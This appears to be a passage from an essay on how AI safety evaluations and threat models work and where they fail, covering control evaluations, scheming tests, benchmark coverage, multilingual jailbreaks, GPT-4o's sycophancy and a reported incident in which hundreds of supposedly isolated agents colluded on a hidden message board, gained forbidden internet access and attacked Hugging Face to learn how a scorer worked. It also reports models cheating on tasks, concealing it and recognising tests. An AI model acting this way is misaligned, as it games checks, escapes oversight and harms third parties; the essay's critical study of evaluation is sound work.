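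The question had also changed. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. This evidence is closer to the threat than any proxy task because it concerns the acceleration itself. But it comes late, because a company can observe the effect only after its staff have begun using the models.

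In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step forward on tasks whose results can be verified. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Evaluators could still argue that models were unable to fully automate AI research, but they based this on trends, information from developers and expert judgement, and much less on low scores.

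For some biological threats, Anthropic could no longer argue that its model was too weak to help. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It argued, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The version for general release, Claude Fable 5.1, had extra safeguards that blocked certain biology tasks.

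Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, had predicted to Transformer that arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm would fail over the following year. Companies would then have to show that their precautions could contain a capable model. One way to do this is a control evaluation, which assumes that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures and tests whether it succeeds. Shlegeris compares this with bank security, which has to work even if some of the tellers are dishonest. A control evaluation doesn't assume that the model lacks ability, but its result still depends on whether the testers tried the strategies that a hostile model would use.

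### When a model behaves badly in a test

A positive result on a capability test is easier to interpret than a negative one, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. Propensity is harder to assess, especially when the threat is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. To test for this, evaluators create a situation where the model might have an incentive to disobey its instructions, and observe whether it lies or tries to get around safety measures.

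A clean result on such a test means little. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios in which it could commit murder, blackmail someone or leak information, and it never took the harmful action. Even if all 30 runs were independent and equally tempting, a model that misbehaved nearly 10 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all of them. Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In a November 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that the environment looked fake or that the task looked like a trap.

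Bad behaviour in a staged situation can mislead too. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised research on scheming. The paper's subtitle compares that research with the quest to teach apes language. According to Harry Mayne's summary in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, they recommend that researchers define what they are testing, include suitable control conditions, and avoid relying on anecdotes or exaggerating their findings. Mayne finds these recommendations hard to dispute, and suspects that the real disagreement is about how far existing studies fall short and how much that matters.

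A model that behaves badly in a scheming test may have a hidden goal, or it may be following an instruction. If the test cannot distinguish these, its result is weak evidence of how often the model would scheme in ordinary use. Running the same scenario without the instruction, as a control, would help to separate the two explanations.

Mayne argues that quality matters because of how researchers and funders use results. They need to know which threats are possible, and then how severe each one is, which depends on how often the behaviour would occur and how much damage it would do. An exaggerated result draws people and money away from other problems. Some researchers reply that frightening demonstrations bring new people and money into the field. Mayne thinks this probably outweighs the distortion, but he adds that the field may lose credibility, that the new money may stay with whichever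 threat was demonstrated, and that poor measurements make it hard to tell whether a remedy works. The last point seems the strongest, because it applies even to someone who cares only about scheming.

Some of the better evidence of bad propensities comes from tests of ordinary ability rather than elaborate scenarios designed to tempt the model. METR concluded from its 2025 evaluations that models which cheated on its tasks knew that users would not want this and did it anyway. Such cases avoid the objection that the evaluator wrote the misbehaviour into the scenario. However, METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so these cases still don't give a reliable rate for ordinary use.

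GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse tendencies, because the company's monitoring had found the incidents and OpenAI had shared them. This is some evidence that the monitoring works, but it may still miss misbehaviour that is more carefully hidden. METR said it could become more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling real improvement from better concealment would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

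## Whether starting from listed threats leaves dangers untested

An evaluator who works backwards from stated threats tests only for those threats. The list reflects what its authors know, can imagine and care about. Testing the listed threats more thoroughly won't reveal a harm that isn't on the list, and repeated clean results may make people too confident. Barnett and Thiergart's conditions for a safety claim include having considered every relevant threat. METR stated in 2024 what its protocol would not catch, but such a statement can include only dangers that its authors have thought of.

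The objection is about coverage, the share of the ways AI could cause harm that a set of evaluations would detect. Nobody can calculate this share, because nobody has a complete list of those ways. Critics therefore have to argue from particular harms that tests missed, and evaluators can miss a harm for different reasons.

An evaluation that starts from a list of threats can miss a danger because the threat was unlisted, untested or mismeasured. Suppose a homeowner pays a locksmith to try to force the kitchen window, but the jewellery is still stolen. The owner may not have thought of the cleaner, who has a key, or may have worried about the back door but never paid anyone to try it. Or the locksmith may have timed how long the window lock held, when a burglar would simply break the glass. Only an unlisted threat counts directly against starting from a list. If a listed threat went untested,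 the evaluators didn't finish the job. If it was mismeasured, they chose a poor proxy task, which can happen however they decided what to study.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by whether researchers are aware of the risk each one tests and whether they understand it.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
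|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Risks that researchers have confirmed and monitor | 170 | Fixed prompts that try to get harmful answers |
| Known unknowns | Behaviour that researchers expect but don't yet understand | 33 | Automated searches for new ways past a model's refusals |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety testers overlook | 5 | Failures on data unlike the training data |
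| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | Herding among several interacting models |

A fixed benchmark can't target the last category, because its designer must have a failure in mind to write the questions and decide which answers count as failures. The two exceptions generate new situations, one by having language models write the test questions and the other by having several models interact. Someone studying the results may then notice something unexpected, such as models getting worse at a task as they get larger. That discovery becomes a known risk once researchers build a benchmark for it.

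The figure of two therefore follows partly from the definition. It is more worrying that only five benchmarks cover unknown knowns, because machine-learning researchers had already documented those problems and safety testers could have looked them up. Yu and colleagues also recommend that every benchmark state which risks it covers and which it leaves out. They found that only 72 of the 210 did so explicitly.

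The review is not strong evidence against threat models, though. Yu and colleagues observe that most current benchmarks use predefined prompts chosen for ease of measurement, a practice that threat modelling was meant to replace.

They also found signs of mismeasurement. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish harms by severity. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference between categories with similar refusal rates. This adjustment suits everyday harms, but it would make a rare catastrophe look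 negligible unless evaluators also took its severity into account.

### Who writes the list

An automated attacker that works through the developers' list of harms cannot detect that one is missing. Several recent studies found that automated attackers uncover more weaknesses in models than human testers do, and at lower cost, and some people conclude that human testers are becoming dispensable. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, replies that these studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed set of harms. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people developers had in mind when they wrote the threat model and the people who actually use the system.

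Bank security provides a precedent. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves had exploited faulty installations and the banks' own procedures, and had hardly ever broken the mathematics. Researchers with backgrounds outside academic cryptography later developed attacks that recover a secret key by timing a computation or measuring its power use.

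To look for a similar gap in AI, Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright because the model couldn't write Yoruba song lyrics at all, so its failure to produce them wasn't evidence of safety. On the remaining 75 requests, Llama gave no unsafe replies in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 out of 375 in total across those languages.

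No native speakers checked the labels, and the experiment can't separate real failures from translation errors or mistakes by the labelling model. Gaikwad's significance test also treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests, each translated five times.

Even if the result is right, it supports only part of the argument. It suggests that omissions follow a pattern, with more failures outside English. But the experiment tried harms already on the list in languages the benchmark had left out, so it found untested threats but no new categories of harm. An automatic procedure found these threats in about two hours on a laptop, after someone had decided to add the languages. To test whether automation can find missing categories of harm, researchers would have to compare it with testers who know the places concerned. Gaikwad accepts that the claim would fail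 if automated attackers did equally well.

Evaluators may also leave out a known threat because they consider it unimportant or not their responsibility. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argue that the focus on weapons of mass destruction draws attention away from military uses of AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. Armed forces are considering general-purpose models for surveillance, intelligence and selecting targets, but tests of general ability reveal little about whether a model is reliable enough for such work. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and have no general test for vehicles.

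This criticism is about what the list contains, not about starting from a list. Khlaaf and Myers West want evaluators to begin with a specified use and a level of risk that society has accepted, then work out how failures could lead to harm. Their approach is stricter than most AI threat modelling, but it also depends on someone identifying the hazards. A developer could reply that an army should test its own systems. That seems right, but it means the army should rely little on the developer's tests, even if they found no problems, when deciding whether to use the model.

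### Two failures that evaluations did not prevent

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and the company's written principles for its models discouraged it, but no evaluation in the release process tested for it.

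OpenAI's threat models may have contributed to its release of a sycophantic model. The safety evaluations that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also admits that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI also used a poor measure. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but people can like flattery that is bad for them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well.

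The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to do so mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR studied only about a week of activity and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

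The Hugging Face incident was a listed threat, if the threat is described broadly. Researchers had long known that models cheat on tasks, and METR had already assessed whether agents inside AI companies could escape human control. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had systems to monitor its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had also already seen an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access in late May.

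The threat looks unlisted when it is described in detail. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, recounts five things she had wrong when she began. She had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, and that either a few had broken out separately or one had spawned the others. She did not expect hundreds of separate agents to work together, with some risking failure at their own tasks to help the group. This is one expert's account of what she guessed after the first reports, not of what she would have predicted beforehand. Still, she thinks about such threats professionally, and she did not guess the form of this one even when she knew that something had happened.

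Whether a threat counts as listed depends on how broadly the list describes it. An entry like "agents escape human control" covers many dangers, but an evaluator can't tell from it which test to run. If the entry instead specifies one agent and one route, the evaluator has a clear test, but that test could miss hundreds of agents working together.

A test designed for the right threat could also have misled evaluators. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure during this kind of exercise, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. An evaluator who had tested only the public product might have found almost nothing, even though the danger remained inside the company.

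### Finding what is not on the list

Developers can revise their lists of threats, but few have committed to a way of finding new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the nonprofit SaferAI, examined twelve companies' published safety frameworks. Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk and don't explain why they leave others out. OpenAI scored highest for covering known risks, at 63 percent, followed by Google DeepMind at 43 percent. All twelve scored 10 percent or less for finding unknown risks. The reviewers assessed only what was in the frameworks, so the scores don't reflect what companies do in practice, such as the open-ended testing Anthropic described in 2022.

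The rules for adding a threat can also make it harder to add new ones. Cohere, one of the twelve companies, excludes self-replication partly because studies of it often lack "clear theoretical threat models". OpenAI includes a risk only if it is measurable. Both rules help a company avoid wasting effort on vague fears, but they may also keep a danger off the list until someone has worked out how to test for it, which brings back some of the old preference for whatever is easy to measure.

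General capability measures depend less on a list of harms, though evaluators still choose the tasks. A company could take a rising time horizon as a warning of trouble, but it couldn't tell from the score what the trouble would be. A measure of skill would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because that was a change in the model's propensities.

Open-ended auditing looks for bad behaviour without fixing every test in advance. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one AI model to hold long conversations with the model under test, inventing users and tools as it goes. Another model scores the transcripts. People still write the starting instructions and choose the behaviours to score, so the audit still depends partly on their assumptions. But the auditing model may create situations that nobody planned, and a person reading the transcripts may notice a problem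 that wasn't being scored.

European rules now encourage open-ended testing. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art methods in many cases. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, which is based on the code, includes open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". According to a statement from the chapter's drafters on *AI Act Documents*, the chapter applies to only about 5 to 15 companies.

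An open-ended test is useful only if the company acts on what it finds, and such findings are often vague. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers, whose work was close to open-ended testing, noticed that something was wrong but did not identify it as sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to its quantitative results. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when user tests look good.

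Gaikwad proposes bringing in testers whose circumstances differ from the developers', and measuring how fast evaluators find new categories of harm as well as how thoroughly they search the existing ones. The rate of discovery would be informative, but a low rate could mean either that few harms remain or that everyone is looking in the same places. Outside testers have assumptions too, and people tend to catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. But two groups with different assumptions are less likely to miss the same thing, which should help most with harms that depend on language, law or custom. Outside testers would probably have helped less with the message board, which surprised even an investigator from outside OpenAI.

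Learning from incidents depends least on prior assumptions, since nobody has to imagine a harm that has already happened. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But people can learn only from incidents that someone notices and reports. Gaikwad points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to people elsewhere. For the most severe threats, the first incident may also come too late for its lessons to help. Even for less severe threats, OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

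METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. Because that question doesn't specify a route, METR could use test results, internal company information and the findings of a red-teaming exercise, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. METR also assessed companies instead of individual models, and designed the process to be repeated regularly, so it could examine agents that were in use before any public release. However, companies could redact information, and METR set a relatively high bar for objecting.

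METR expected that agents would be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust within months. The attack on Hugging Face happened about two months later. Cotra thinks the attack fell short of a covert, lasting rogue deployment but was a large step towards one. METR had usefully warned of the general danger without foreseeing the form it would take. But its framework of means, motive and opportunity presupposes a culprit. It would not lead an evaluator to look for a model that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery, or for an army that depends on an unreliable model to choose targets.
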